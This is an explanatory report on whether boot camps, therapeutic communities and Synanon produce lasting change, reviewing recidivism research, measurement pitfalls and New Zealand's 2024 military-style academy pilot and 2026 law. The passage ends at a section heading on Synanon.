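# Whether intensive resocialization programs produce change that lasts outside the institution

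## What are resocialization programs, and how is lasting change measured?

Resocialization is a deliberate attempt to replace a person's habits, values and self-image with new ones, usually in a closed setting. Armies do this to recruits, and religious orders do it to novices. American prisons and drug programs have tried it on offenders and addicts, hoping the changes would last after people left. Sociologists also use the word more loosely. *Resocialization and Total Institutions* (Gould and Howson, 2021) applies it to anyone who has to learn the norms of an unfamiliar setting, including a student starting college. It describes intensive resocialization as a process in which staff first cut newcomers off from their old lives and break down their old self-image, then build a new one with rewards and punishments.

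Resocialization programs usually take place in a total institution, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term in *Asylums* (1961) for a place cut off from wider society where people sleep, work and play under one authority. Most people do these things in different places, with different company and under different bosses. Residents of a total institution do them all in one place, as a group, on a timetable that officials impose as part of a single plan. The recruit arrives with an idea of himself that depended on his arrangements at home, loses those arrangements on entry, and goes through a series of humiliations. Goffman thought that institutions often did this without meaning to, but boot camps do it deliberately.

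### The boot camp

A correctional boot camp is a residential program for offenders built on military drill, physical training and strict discipline. Georgia and Oklahoma opened the first ones in 1983. State prison systems ran 75 camps for adults by 1995 but only 51 by 2000, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Correctional Boot Camps* (2003), a review of ten years of research. The typical inmate is a young man with a nonviolent conviction and a short criminal record, who volunteers because three to six months in camp will replace a longer prison term. MacKenzie and Hebert (1996), in *Correctional Boot Camps*, trace the hope behind the camps to military basic training, after which the recruit "has become a different person."

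On the first day, drill instructors, as the camps call their guards, give rapid-fire orders about when inmates may speak, how to address staff and how to stand at attention. Staff shave the men's heads and cut the women's hair short. From then on, inmates refer to themselves as "this inmate" and begin and end each sentence with "sir" or "madam."

In *Shock Incarceration and Boot-Camp Prisons*, MacKenzie and Grittner describe an ordinary day. Inmates get up before dawn (5 a.m. at one Federal Bureau of Prisons camp), clean their quarters and march to an hour or more of calisthenics and running. They march to breakfast, stand at parade rest until they are served, sit when ordered and eat without talking. They then work for six to eight hours, usually at hard labor such as cleaning parks or public roads. In the late afternoon they do more exercise or drill. After a quick dinner they attend rehabilitation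 classes until nine, then have a little time to shine their shoes and get their clothes ready for the morning.

Staff punish misconduct immediately, usually with push-ups. *Boot Camps and Justice* (Atkinson, 1995) describes a more unusual punishment, in which inmates carried a heavy log, which the camp called a "learning experience," for days. Inmates dismissed for serious offenses either serve a longer term in an ordinary prison or return to court for a new sentence. Those who finish the program perform their drill at a graduation ceremony, often with their families watching, and go home under supervision.

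Camps differ widely in what they add to this core. A 90-day program in Florida set aside only 15 days for drug treatment and education. New York's camps ran for six months, put every inmate through more than 200 hours of drug treatment, and organized each platoon as a small therapeutic community.

### The therapeutic community

A therapeutic community (TC) is a residential program in which residents' shared life, rules and mutual criticism are the main treatment. The first, Synanon, opened in California in 1958 for people addicted to drugs, and most TCs still treat addiction. *Therapeutic Communities*, a report by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), describes a day that starts and ends with a house meeting, with jobs, seminars, group sessions, individual counseling and some scheduled personal time in between. Residents lead the morning meeting, which lasts 30 to 45 minutes, according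 to *Structured Socialisation*, a training handout on TCs.

Everyone works, and residents form a hierarchy. Newcomers start low and earn responsibility, status and privileges by working hard and meeting the community's expectations. Senior residents act as role models and correct others. In a "pull-up," one resident tells another specifically what conduct has to change. Residents also confront one another about their thinking and behavior in scheduled encounter groups. Residents who break the rules face sanctions.

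A full stay used to take 18 to 24 months, but funding and insurance limits have cut many programs to 3, 6 or 12 months. A stay begins with immersion, which is meant to break the resident's ties to drug-using life, followed by a long middle period of therapy. In the final stage, residents look for work or schooling, and staff arrange aftercare, meaning treatment, supervision or support that continues after a resident leaves.

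A therapeutic community (TC) only partly fits Goffman's description of a total institution. Residents live, work and sleep in one place on one timetable. But Goffman's institutions keep staff and inmates apart, with almost no movement between the two groups, whereas TC residents can become staff. More than half of TC staff are themselves in recovery, according to a national survey cited by NIDA. Boot camps don't plan for inmates to become drill instructors. If people take on a new identity more readily when they can see themselves in the person teaching it, TCs should have an advantage over boot camps.

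### Three outcomes that people confuse

People who say one of these programs works may mean that residents behave well inside, that they leave with better attitudes, or that they behave differently months or years later. According to the National Institute of Justice review, boot camps almost always improved inmates' behavior and attitudes during the program. Youths in the camps became less impulsive and more positive in their social attitudes, while youths in ordinary facilities got worse on both counts. With few exceptions, however, the camps did not reduce recidivism (return to crime after a program).

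Good conduct inside the institution is weak evidence of lasting change. Inmates have hardly any free time to misuse, a drill instructor is always nearby, and dismissal means a longer sentence, so even an inmate with no intention of changing has good reason to behave.

Inmates' attitudes on leaving are only slightly better evidence of lasting change. MacKenzie and Grittner report that inmates close to graduation said they were drug free and healthy and had changed for the better. The inmates also said they had signed up to spend less time in prison. They may well have believed they had changed, but they had not yet tested the change outside the program.

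Some findings that sound like outcomes only measure what happens inside the program. NIDA cites a study in which residents who gave their peers more pull-ups (verbal corrections), and returned the ones they got, were more likely to graduate. That is useful to people who run therapeutic communities, but it doesn't show what the graduates did after they left.

### What would have happened anyway

A camp's director might report that 55 of 100 graduates stayed out of trouble for two years. Whether that is a good result depends on what the same people would have done without the camp. Camps tend to select young, nonviolent offenders with short records, many of whom would have stopped offending on their own. MacKenzie and Hebert complain that administrators announce outstandingly low recidivism rates without a reasonable control group or any mention of how long the graduates have been out.

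Comparing people before and after a program can't show whether the program caused the change. In a large American study sponsored by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, weekly cocaine use among former therapeutic community residents was half as common five years later as in the year before they entered treatment. It also fell by half among methadone patients and people in outpatient counseling. The three treatments may be equally effective, or people may enter treatment at their lowest point and many may improve afterwards regardless of the treatment they receive.

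Researchers need a second group of similar people who did not go through the program. They can match the groups on traits such as age and record, or adjust for differences statistically, but only for traits that someone documented, and determination to change rarely is. Random assignment avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who enters the program, which spreads determination and other unmeasured traits roughly evenly between the groups.

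Welsh, Zajac and Bucklen ran such a lottery at Chester, a Pennsylvania prison for men with serious drug problems. Drug and Alcohol Findings summarizes their 2014 trial in *For whom does prison-based drug treatment work?* Of 831 new arrivals, 790 agreed to take part. The researchers excluded 59 whose needs seemed to require the TC, and randomly assigned the other 731 to a year in the prison's TC or a year of outpatient counseling. Logistical problems and missing data left 604 to analyze. The control group received 150 hours of counseling, compared with 1,300 hours of treatment in the TC, so the trial can show whether the TC works better than counseling but not whether it works better than no treatment. Boot camp studies have the same limit, since the comparison offenders went to prison or on probation.

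### Counting reoffending

Researchers usually measure recidivism by arrest, conviction or imprisonment. In *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (2005), the main systematic review of boot camps, Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell prefer arrest because prosecutors and judges have the least influence over it. A judge may be quicker to imprison a defendant who has already been through boot camp, for example, which would make the camp's graduates look worse on imprisonment even if they had not committed more crime.

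Recidivism is harder to interpret when it includes technical violations, which are breaches of parole conditions, such as a missed appointment, that can send someone back to prison without a new crime. Graduates under intensive supervision have more chances to be caught for them. One Washington State camp had higher recidivism than its comparison group because so many graduates lost their parole, mostly for technical violations. Wilson and colleagues exclude these violations where they can, but doing so also leaves out some new crimes, because prosecutors often decline to try a parolee for a new offense when parole officials can simply send him back to prison.

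Researchers must also decide how long to follow participants, since a short follow-up can miss a relapse and a long one loses track of people. Wilson and colleagues use the longest follow-up that still covers at least 90 percent of the original sample. Official records help because researchers don't have to track down former inmates, but state prison records (Chester's measure) miss anyone jailed in another state.

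### The odds ratio

To put studies on a common scale, reviewers often use the odds ratio: the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Say 45 of 100 camp residents reoffend, and 50 of 100 comparison offenders do. The camp's odds of reoffending are 45 to 55, or 0.82. The comparison group's are 50 to 50, or 1. Wilson and colleagues arrange the division so that a result above 1 favors the camp:

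(50 ÷ 50) ÷ (45 ÷ 55) = 1.22

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 would mean that the camp's residents did worse. Other researchers divide the other way round and would report the same result as 0.82, so readers need to know which way a study divides. Here, an odds ratio of 1.22 means five fewer reoffenders in every hundred people, which is a tenth fewer than in the comparison group, not 22 percent fewer.

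With only 100 people in each group, the result is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.70 to 2.13, so the camp might help a lot or might do harm. Researchers use meta-analysis to reduce this uncertainty by averaging the odds ratios of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

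### Who finishes

Averaging the results of several studies does not correct for selection bias, which is a difference in results that comes from who entered or stayed in a group. This bias is a constant risk in programs that people can quit or fail.

A program that has no effect might admit 100 people, half of whom drop out. Of the 100 who entered, 60 would reoffend, the same number as in a control group of 100.

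| Group | People | Reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the program | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Dropped out | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All entrants | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Controls | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Comparing only the finishers with the controls gives reoffending rates of 40 and 60 percent, an odds ratio of 2.25, even though the program had no effect. The gap appears because people steady enough to finish were already less likely to reoffend. The control group contains people just as steady, but nobody can identify them because they had no program to finish.

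Many boot camp evaluations left out dropouts, which can seem fair because dropouts never received the full program. One study found significantly lower recidivism among graduates of Oregon's adult camp, but it excluded dropouts, and the program's failure rate was 52 percent. Dismissal rates elsewhere ranged from 8 percent in Georgia in 1989 to 80 percent in Wisconsin in 1993. When 80 percent of participants are dismissed, a study of graduates covers only the most determined fifth.

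The remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each group, including those who dropped out. In the example, it correctly gives 60 percent for both groups. At Chester, the analysts kept each man in the group the lottery had assigned him to, whether or not he completed treatment, but the 127 men missing from the data make this an imperfect example.

Comparing everyone sent to a program, including those who drop out, can make its effect on finishers look smaller than it is. If the program in the table had halved reoffending among its 50 finishers, from 20 people to 10, the full comparison would show 50 percent reoffending against 60 percent without the program. That difference understates the benefit for a resident who is sure to finish, but it is still the right figure for a judge deciding where to send people, because some of them will drop out.

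The same problem affects a popular finding about TCs, that longer stays go with better results. NIDA reports that people who stay at least 90 days do better than people who leave sooner. The extra weeks may help, but most residents who drop out do so in the first few months, so the finding largely compares stayers with dropouts. Stayers can do better even when a program has no effect, as in the useless program above, where they reoffended at half the rate of those who left.

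## Do correctional boot camps reduce reoffending?

On average, correctional boot camps do not reduce reoffending. Wilson and colleagues reviewed the studies, up to the end of 2003, that compared reoffending after release among boot camp residents and people in prison, on probation or in some other facility. The two groups reoffended at almost the same rate. Results varied a great deal between camps, with some doing clearly better than their comparison groups and others clearly worse. Much of the debate has been about whether the better camps had features that others could copy.

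### The average camp

Wilson and colleagues identified 152 possible studies, obtained 144 and kept 32. Several of these covered more than one camp or group of residents, so the 32 studies produced 43 comparisons. All the camps were American except one in Canada and two in Britain. About two-thirds of the studies were government reports. This is an advantage because journals tend to publish striking results, so a review based only on journal articles can miss programs that had no effect.

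The smallest comparison covered 60 people, at a Florida camp for girls, and the largest covered 59,136 people released in New York State. Because pooling all the participants would have produced a result that mostly reflected New York, the reviewers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from camp to camp and keeps one very large study from dominating the result.

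The average odds ratio was 1.02, where values above 1 favor the camps. If half of the comparison group reoffended, 49.5 percent of camp residents would, a difference of one person in 200. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.14, which on the same assumption means from about 53 percent of camp residents reoffending to about 47 percent. A small average benefit or harm is therefore still possible.

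The odds ratio varied slightly with the measure of reoffending, from 0.96 for arrests to 1.10 for convictions and 1.11 for returns to custody. None of these differed from 1 by more than chance could explain.

Wilson and colleagues also checked whether the camps had an early benefit that wore off. They had used the longest reliable follow-up from each study, which could hide a brief improvement after release. When they repeated the analysis with the first results each study reported, the findings hardly changed. So the typical camp doesn't seem to have a benefit that fades gradually over the years. Any change inside the camp either never carried over to conduct outside or disappeared before the first follow-up.

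### Why results differ so much between camps

The 43 results vary more than chance would produce. If every camp had the same true effect, the reviewers' measure of variation would have been around 42, but it was 152. Differences among the camps, residents or studies must account for the extra variation, and the reviewers examined the possible explanations one at a time.

| Group of studies | Comparisons | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Camp residents reoffending, if 50% of the comparison group does |
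|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.14 | 49.5% |
| Randomized | 4 | 0.92 | 0.61 to 1.38 | 52% |
| Juvenile camps | 17 | 0.94 | 0.76 to 1.15 | 52% |
| Adult camps | 26 | 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.22 | 49% |
| Camp against jail or prison | 17 | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.32 | 47% |
| Camp against probation | 3 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.84 | 64% |

Weak research methods explain little of the variation. Studies that matched the two groups, or adjusted for differences between them, gave nearly the same average as studies that did neither. Studies that left out dropouts had a lower average than those that kept them in (0.94 against 1.06), even though leaving them out should make a camp look more effective. The two sets of studies covered different camps, so this comparison doesn't show that leaving out dropouts is harmless. All seven comparisons from Florida's county camps for juveniles were in the set without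 dropouts, and those camps may have been less effective, or have had tougher residents, than the camps in the other set.

The choice of comparison group seems to matter more. Camp residents did slightly better than people who went to jail or prison and much worse than people on probation. Wilson and colleagues put little weight on the probation figure because it comes from only three studies. If the figure is real, two explanations are plausible. Judges may give probation to people who are less likely to reoffend and send the others to camp, in which case camp residents would reoffend more whatever happened there. Or confinement itself may increase reoffending, for example by making people lose their jobs, and a few months in camp may increase it less than a longer prison term but more than no confinement. In that case, the camps' small advantage over prison could come entirely from the shorter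 stay.

Whether North Carolina's 120-day camp appeared to reduce reoffending depended on the comparison group. In *The total effects of boot camps that house juveniles*, Meade and Steiner (2010) reviewed studies of camps that admitted anyone under 18, including two studies of this camp that each followed people for about three years. Camp residents were significantly more likely to be rearrested than offenders on probation, but significantly less likely than offenders under house arrest with electronic monitoring.

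### Does treatment make the difference?

Many defenders of boot camps would concede that drill alone does little and say that the good camps are the ones with serious treatment. To test this, Wilson and colleagues separated camps that mainly emphasized rehabilitation, such as counseling, education and drug treatment, from camps where rehabilitation was secondary to drill and exercise. They placed England's Thorn Cross regime and Pennsylvania's camp in the rehabilitation-focused group.

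The treatment-focused camps had an average odds ratio of 1.10, and the others 0.90. If half of the comparison group reoffends, about 48 percent of people from the treatment-focused camps would reoffend, compared with 53 percent from the others. A difference of five people in a hundred would be worth having, but the p-value was .11. This means that if the emphasis on treatment made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 11 times in 100. Researchers usually want fewer than 5.

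Juvenile camps with counseling had an odds ratio of 1.02, compared with 0.68 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. However, only three juvenile camps had no counseling, and the gap shrank when the reviewers adjusted for differences in research methods. Juvenile camps that offered drug treatment had somewhat better results than those that didn't, while adult camps that offered it had somewhat worse results, but neither difference was significant.

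Meade and Steiner's count of studies of camps for juvenile delinquents gives a similar picture. Of 23 studies, 14 found no difference in reoffending, 5 found less among camp residents and 4 found more. Sorting the 23 by whether the camp offered rehabilitative treatment gives this:

| | Less reoffending | No difference | More reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment offered | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| No treatment offered | 1 | 2 | 3 |

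Of the 17 studies of camps with treatment, 12 found no difference in reoffending, so treatment did not make a reduction likely. Camps with treatment may still have been less likely to increase reoffending. That would fit the counseling finding, but the two reviews share many studies, so they are not independent evidence.

Both reviews also had to rely on sparse descriptions of what the camps did. Wilson and colleagues counted a treatment as present if a report mentioned it, so a weekly Narcotics Anonymous meeting could count the same as a full therapeutic community. Wilson and colleagues recorded counseling and drug treatment at the camp in Cleveland, Ohio, but Meade and Steiner recorded no rehabilitative treatment there. This disagreement matters because the bottom row of the table has only six studies, and Cleveland is one of the three with bad results.

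How much treatment a camp provides may predict reoffending better than whether it provides any. Meade and Steiner point to a study by MacKenzie and Souryal of camps in eight states, seven of which admitted people under 18. Three of those seven states saw some reduction in reoffending, and they were also the three where inmates spent the largest share of their time on rehabilitation. Louisiana's graduates were arrested less and lost their parole less often. In Illinois, fewer graduates lost their parole for new crimes, but more lost it for technical violations. In New York, where inmates spent 5.6 hours a day on education and treatment, only technical violations fell. With seven states and several measures of reoffending in each, some encouraging pattern was likely to appear by chance.

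### Is the military part to blame?

Wilson and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion about drill than about treatment. All the camps had a military atmosphere, strict discipline and hard physical training, but they differed in almost everything else. If those shared features reduced crime, the results should favor the camps on average, even if other features made some camps more or less effective. The average shows no such benefit, so the reviewers conclude that the military component does not work.

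Drill could still help a little, even with an average effect near zero, if something else the camps share, such as housing young offenders together, does about the same amount of harm. The review could not separate the two effects because every camp in it had both features. The distinction hardly matters to a judge deciding whether to send someone to camp, since that person would get both, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to run a military regime in some other form.

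The reviewers disclose that MacKenzie had already argued in print that boot camps are ineffective without therapy and aftercare. They still say that the pattern may be due to chance, even though the 1.10 for treatment-focused camps could be used to support that argument.

Camp residents reoffended no more on average than people in the alternatives, mainly prison, jail and juvenile facilities. This contradicts the camps' harshest critics, who expected humiliation and shouting to make residents more criminal. Because camp terms are often shorter, a state might reasonably want camps to free beds, even if they don't reduce crime. Wilson and colleagues accept that as a possible reason to keep camps, and object only to justifying them by claiming that they reduce crime.

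Meade and Steiner go further and suggest that some states closed their juvenile camps too early. Three studies they found reported that juvenile camps reduced the number of confinement beds a state needed, and two of the three also reported savings. The savings depend on who chooses the residents. When juvenile correctional officials pick them from youths already in custody, each place in camp replaces a longer stay elsewhere. When judges choose, they may send youths who would otherwise have gone home on probation, and the camp then adds to the number locked up. The case for camps as cheap confinement also has to account for the abuse in some of them, which led to serious injuries and deaths that reoffending rates don't measure.

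### The randomized trials

The four randomized comparisons in the Campbell review had an average odds ratio of 0.92, slightly against the camps. Three of them left out residents who didn't finish, which should have made the camps look better, and two had serious problems with missing participants. The reviewers therefore found the slightly negative result surprising and took it as further evidence that the camps don't work.

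Meade and Steiner list five randomized trials of juvenile camps, including one in Indiana that the Campbell review does not have.

| Camp | People (camp / comparison) | Measure | Follow-up | Result for camp residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, Alabama | 187 / 187 | Reconviction | 28 months | No difference |
| Denver, Colorado | 124 / 116 | Reconviction | 28 months | No difference |
| Cleveland, Ohio | 170 / 172 | New conviction | 21 to 24 months | More reoffending |
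| Indiana | 107 / 98 | Return to custody | 4 to 6 months | No difference |
| California | 344 / 277 | Rearrest | 2 to 9 years | No difference |

None of the five studies found less reoffending among camp residents. Meade and Steiner's count includes five favorable studies, but two of those had no comparison group and showed only that youths offended less after camp than before it, or that their offending declined over time.

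California's trial is the strongest of the five. It is the only one of the four randomized comparisons in the Campbell review that kept dropouts in the analysis and had no apparent problem with missing participants. The program, called LEAD, put youths aged 14 to 17 through four months of camp followed by intensive parole, while the comparison group went to ordinary juvenile facilities. Wilson and colleagues classed it as a camp whose main emphasis was treatment. Jean Bottcher and Michael Ezell published the long follow-up in 2005, using arrest records covering between two and nine years, and found no difference in rearrest. The follow-up was long enough to have a fair chance of detecting a benefit that appeared only years later, as youths grew up and used what the camp had taught them. The program did reduce California's need for confinement beds by 126 a year.

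The Maryland trial, which MacKenzie, Bierie and Mitchell reported in 2007, tested a boot camp for adults that included cognitive behavioral treatment, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking that leads them to offend. Camp residents had slightly lower recidivism than the control group, but independent evaluators found that staff did not deliver the treatment very well. Meade and Steiner think that a camp with good treatment can reduce reoffending and that poor delivery kept the effect small in Maryland. They may be right, but a camp with no effect will also often produce a slight difference by chance. Deciding between the two explanations would require a trial of a camp that delivered the treatment properly.

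A finding of "no difference" can mean that a study was too small to detect one. Seven of Meade and Steiner's 14 studies with no difference came from Florida's county camps and had between 28 and 64 youths in each group. If 30 of the 60 people in a comparison group reoffended, a camp with 60 residents would have to reduce that number to 19 for the difference to be statistically significant. A camp that prevented five or six of those 30 from reoffending would be counted as making no difference. The Campbell review averages odds ratios, which handles this problem better than counting studies, and it still finds almost no effect.

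### Better attitudes, same reoffending

Boot camps change what residents say about themselves. Meade and Steiner found seven studies of attitudes and adjustment in camps for juvenile delinquents, and five of them reported several improvements, such as higher self-esteem or less depression. All ten studies of camps that mixed juveniles with adults reported at least one improvement. In Georgia, South Carolina and Texas, inmates' attitudes became significantly less antisocial during camp, but their reoffending over the next one or two years was no different from that of the comparison groups.

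In Oklahoma, inmates' confidence in a boot camp was a poor guide to whether they would reoffend. Most of the 83 inmates researchers surveyed believed the camp had rehabilitated them. But when the same researchers compared 560 camp inmates with 802 others, the camp group was significantly more likely to be convicted again within 30 months. The groups may have differed from the start, because the researchers did little to make them comparable.

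At a boot camp run by a Texas school district, the 23 children who answered researchers' questions thought more highly of the program at the end than at the start, but were less convinced that it would keep them out of trouble. Their doubts were consistent with a separate comparison, which found that the camp's participants were significantly more likely than other youths to be arrested over the following 6 to 12 months.

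The researcher Sheldon Zhang studied a six-month camp for young drug offenders in Los Angeles County in three ways. A group of 137 youths, studied without a comparison group, reported less delinquency in the year after camp than before it. In a comparison of 100 camp youths with 100 others, the camp youths reported significantly more delinquency. Zhang also compared the official records of 427 camp youths with those of 427 matched youths over five years and found no difference.

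Programs that parents choose may do better. The National Guard runs a 22-week residential program in Wisconsin for teenagers aged 16 to 18 who enter voluntarily. Two studies found that participants had fewer arrests and fewer drug or alcohol problems six months later than teenagers on the waiting list. A third found no difference at 36 months. The program may have had a real benefit that faded, which would make it an exception to the Campbell pattern. But all three studies relied on reports from parents, who had reason to hope that sending a child away for five months had worked.

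### New Zealand's academy: twelve weeks without a fight

New Zealand tried again in 2024 with a program the government called a Military-Style Academy, whose design took account of much of this research. Oranga Tamariki, the ministry for children, opened it that July in a separate wing of a youth justice residence, for boys with long records of serious offending. The boys spent twelve weeks in residence and then nine months in the community with a mentor. Military routine took up part of the day, and the program also included therapy, individual tutoring, Māori cultural education and work with the boys' families.

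According to Oranga Tamariki's *Final evaluation report Military-Style Academy Pilot* (2025), prepared by an outside team called Tiria, eleven boys took part in all or some of the pilot. One left after two weeks and was replaced, one died early in the community phase, and one entered the adult justice system near the end. Eight completed the whole year. All were Māori, most were 17, and almost all had used drugs or alcohol. On average, they had committed nearly nine offenses each in the six months before entering custody. Their histories were very different from those of the nonviolent first-time offenders many American camps preferred.

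The program went well while the boys were inside. They had no physical fights with one another or with staff in twelve weeks, whereas physical conflict was a regular occurrence in the country's other youth justice residences. Staff gave much of the credit to the stability of the group. Boys usually come and go from a residence, but these ten started together and, with one exception, stayed together. The drill and the extra therapy may also have helped, but the pilot can't separate these effects.

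The program's clinical staff also rated each boy's protective factors (traits and circumstances that make violence less likely, such as resilience, motivation, good relationships and outside support). Most of the average ratings rose during the twelve weeks, then partly fell back by the end of the nine months at home. Staff who work closely with a boy may see more progress than a stranger would, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but such optimism is a less likely explanation for the later fall.

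### After the boys went home

Most of the academy boys reoffended within two months of release, about as many as in a matched group of nine from ordinary youth justice residences. Ministry analysts also used police records to compare the six months after release with the six months before entry, and those results were more encouraging. The academy boys took longer to reoffend than the matched group, and two-thirds of them reduced the seriousness of their worst offense, compared with 22 percent of the matched group. The academy boys' violent offending fell by two-thirds.

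The analysts also combined the measures. Five of the nine academy boys in the analysis reduced the frequency, the total seriousness and the maximum seriousness of their offending, compared with two of the nine in the matched group. (The report gives five of nine as 59 percent. It is 56.)

These numbers are too small to show much. The gap between two-thirds and 22 percent is six boys against two. If the academy had no effect, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still appear about 15 percent of the time. A gap of at least five boys against two would appear about one time in three. The academy boys had also all agreed to join, so they may have been more willing to change than the matched group from the start. The evaluators call the findings indicative only.

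Still, the measure of seriousness matters, because a yes-or-no measure of reoffending counts a boy who used to commit aggravated robbery and now steals cars the same as a boy who has not changed at all. Most of the American studies used yes-or-no measures, so they would miss this kind of improvement. Participants in some of the camps in the Campbell average may have improved in this way too.

The evaluation also reports that therapy mostly stopped when the boys went home, because social workers had neither the time nor the training to continue it. The clinical team could offer only some help, largely by video call, and staff who had worked with the boys in residence returned to their previous jobs. Some boys waited for housing or other things in their transition plans, and saw the delays as "broken promises." Mentors were supposed to spend 30 hours a week with each boy at first, but this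 usually dropped to one contact a week if he went back into custody. The boys also returned to the risks staff had worried about: friends who offended, drugs, boredom and days without structure.

The report does not give the overall reoffending rate. The ministry withholds any statistic that could identify a young person, which is a risk in a group this small. If every boy had reoffended, publishing the rate would reveal to anyone who knew a participant that he had committed another offense. However, the Otago Daily Times article *Bootcamps bill kicked over line* reports that seven of the ten reoffended.

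The seven-in-ten reoffending figure has become part of the political argument, but it is weak evidence of whether the academy worked. It would be a dismal result for a camp full of first-time offenders, but it could be ordinary or even good for these boys, who had been offending about three times every two months before they went into custody. Most of the matched group reoffended too.

### From a pilot to a law

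In November 2024, about when the first boys were going home and before the results were available, the government introduced a bill to make the academies a permanent sentencing option. Parliament passed it under urgency on 17 September 2026, after which it needed only royal assent to take effect. The bill lets the Youth Court send 14- to 17-year-olds to an academy (News Wire, *Boot camps become law as Parliament passes youth offending bill under urgency*, 2026). To qualify, a young person must have a record of at least two offenses that carry ten years or more in prison, and the court must be satisfied that earlier interventions failed and that the young person is likely to reoffend.

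Karen Chhour, the minister for children, defended the new order as a combination of discipline, education, therapy and planning for the return home. The children's commissioner, Jane Searle, welcomed the investment in these young people but not the military model. "You cannot march young people into good behaviour," she said. Searle is right that there is no good evidence for military drill. But Chhour's academy is designed to include a year of therapy and mentoring, so the American average is a weaker guide to it.

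The law also drops the pilot's condition that boys choose to take part. The Otago Daily Times reports that a young person under the new order can't leave except in extreme circumstances. Courts will therefore be able to send boys who would have refused to join the pilot, and the calm of its first twelve weeks may not carry over to them. A second voluntary pilot was still running when the bill passed, and two participants had already left it. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Boot Camp Backlash* that the opposition Labour Party had called for an end to the program earlier that month, after two alleged assaults.

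Labour promised to scrap the law if it won the election on 7 November. It did not win, and the three governing parties fell one seat short of a majority. They took 65 of the 130 seats in the final count, according to WSOC-TV's *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a centrist newcomer*, while Labour and its allies took 58 and Opportunity, a new centrist party, took seven. Opportunity's support would be enough to keep the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, in office but not enough to put Labour in.

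On 27 November, Luxon was still heading a caretaker government, which can't make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, as *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) explains. His National Party and one of its partners, ACT, both campaigned for the camps in 2023, so a new government under him would have little reason to repeal the law. Opportunity campaigned on evidence-based policy, and if it asks for evidence on the academies, the government can offer an evaluation that covered nine boys over six months.

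## Did people who left Synanon stay off drugs?

Nobody knows how many people who left Synanon stayed off drugs, because Synanon never followed them up. Its founder, Charles Dederich, guessed in 1971 that about one in ten had stayed clean outside for up to two years. People who stayed at Synanon did give up drugs, many after prisons and hospitals had failed to help them. The surviving figures don't show whether Synanon changed those people or only kept them away from heroin while they lived there.

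### A house run by former addicts

Dederich was an alcoholic who had stopped drinking with the help of Alcoholics Anonymous. He loved its meetings but thought the members went too easy on one another. If a man claimed two years of sobriety, nobody could reply that they had just seen him in a bar. Dederich began holding blunter meetings in his own room, and in 1958 he used a $33 unemployment check to rent a storefront near Santa Monica. Heroin addicts started coming too. The alcoholics told him to throw them out and left when he refused. This account comes from John Stallone, who joined Synanon in 1965, in Distillations' podcast history *Treating America's Opioid Addiction* (2018).

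Before Synanon, heroin addicts could get treatment only in federal penitentiaries and hospital detoxification units, according to *Therapeutic Communities and the Cultural Politics of Addiction Treatment, 1958-1974* (Clark, 2014). The federal prison hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, treated tens of thousands of addicts, with poor results. *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs* (Brecher, 1972) cites a study that traced 1,912 of its former patients for one to four and a half years. Only 6.6 percent stayed abstinent throughout. Stallone went to Lexington at 18 and was using heroin again before he got back to his neighborhood.

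Newcomers to Synanon quit drugs cold turkey in a house run by former addicts, not doctors. Stallone met men there who had been clean for a year or two and decided that if they could do it, he could too.

### The Game

Residents called their confrontation sessions the Game. Maillet (1972), a US Army officer, spent ten days at Synanon to see whether it could help soldiers with drug problems, and watched ten sessions. About a dozen people sat in a circle with no appointed leader, and the only rules were against violence and threats of violence.

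One player would accuse another of something specific, such as shoddy carpentry, laziness or doing favors for friends at the clothing store. The others asked questions, added examples and joined in with ridicule and shouting. The accused player had to defend himself, even if he was crying, and if his defense failed, the group demanded to know what he would do about it. Then the players turned to someone else. Sessions lasted hours, and residents usually played at least twice a week.

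Between sessions of the Game, residents had to be courteous and cheerful. During a session, a worker could verbally attack his boss. Players were not allowed to agree to spare a friend or spouse, and if they suspected such a deal, they attacked that too. Addicts who had covered for one another on the street had to inform on one another at Synanon.

Maillet thought that a resident attacked in the Game could only change his behavior, persuade the group that it was acceptable, or leave. The resident had almost no outside contacts who might take his side. This helps explain why the Game controlled conduct so well inside Synanon, but it is also a reason to doubt that the control would last once residents left and no longer faced a dozen accusers twice a week.

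Synanon's ban on smoking shows how strong the pressure on members was. *Shaved Heads, Snipped Tubes, Imperial Marines, and Dope Fiends* (Pendle, 2012) reports that Synanon banned cigarettes for everyone when Dederich's doctors advised him to give them up. Several hundred members left over the ban, according to Maillet, but well over a thousand former heavy smokers stayed. Many former heroin addicts told him that tobacco had been harder to give up than heroin.

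### Work and rank

Everyone at Synanon worked, and newcomers started with unskilled jobs. Stallone's first was sniffing donated milk to check whether it had gone bad. Residents who behaved well and took on responsibility got better jobs, nicer rooms and more privacy. Those who broke the rules got a "haircut," which was usually a fierce scolding from senior members. Sometimes a man could choose to have his head shaved instead of being expelled.

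New members received about $1.50 a week, and most had to wait five years before Synanon would consider them for a salary. Everyone on the payroll, including the executives, earned $50 a month. But former addicts held most of the senior positions, so a newcomer could see what he might become if he stayed off drugs.

Most of these rewards were worth nothing outside Synanon. A resident who had risen from sniffing milk to managing a building lost his job, home and standing when he left, and he probably had little money saved. Synanon called people who left "splittees," and Maillet compares using that label to calling a paratrooper a quitter.

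A few residents took their new habits into jobs with outside firms while they lived at Synanon. Maillet reports that their employers found them remarkably hardworking and honest. But these residents still had to answer to the community when they got home, and nobody tested whether they would have worked as well, or stayed off drugs, after moving out.

### The end of graduation

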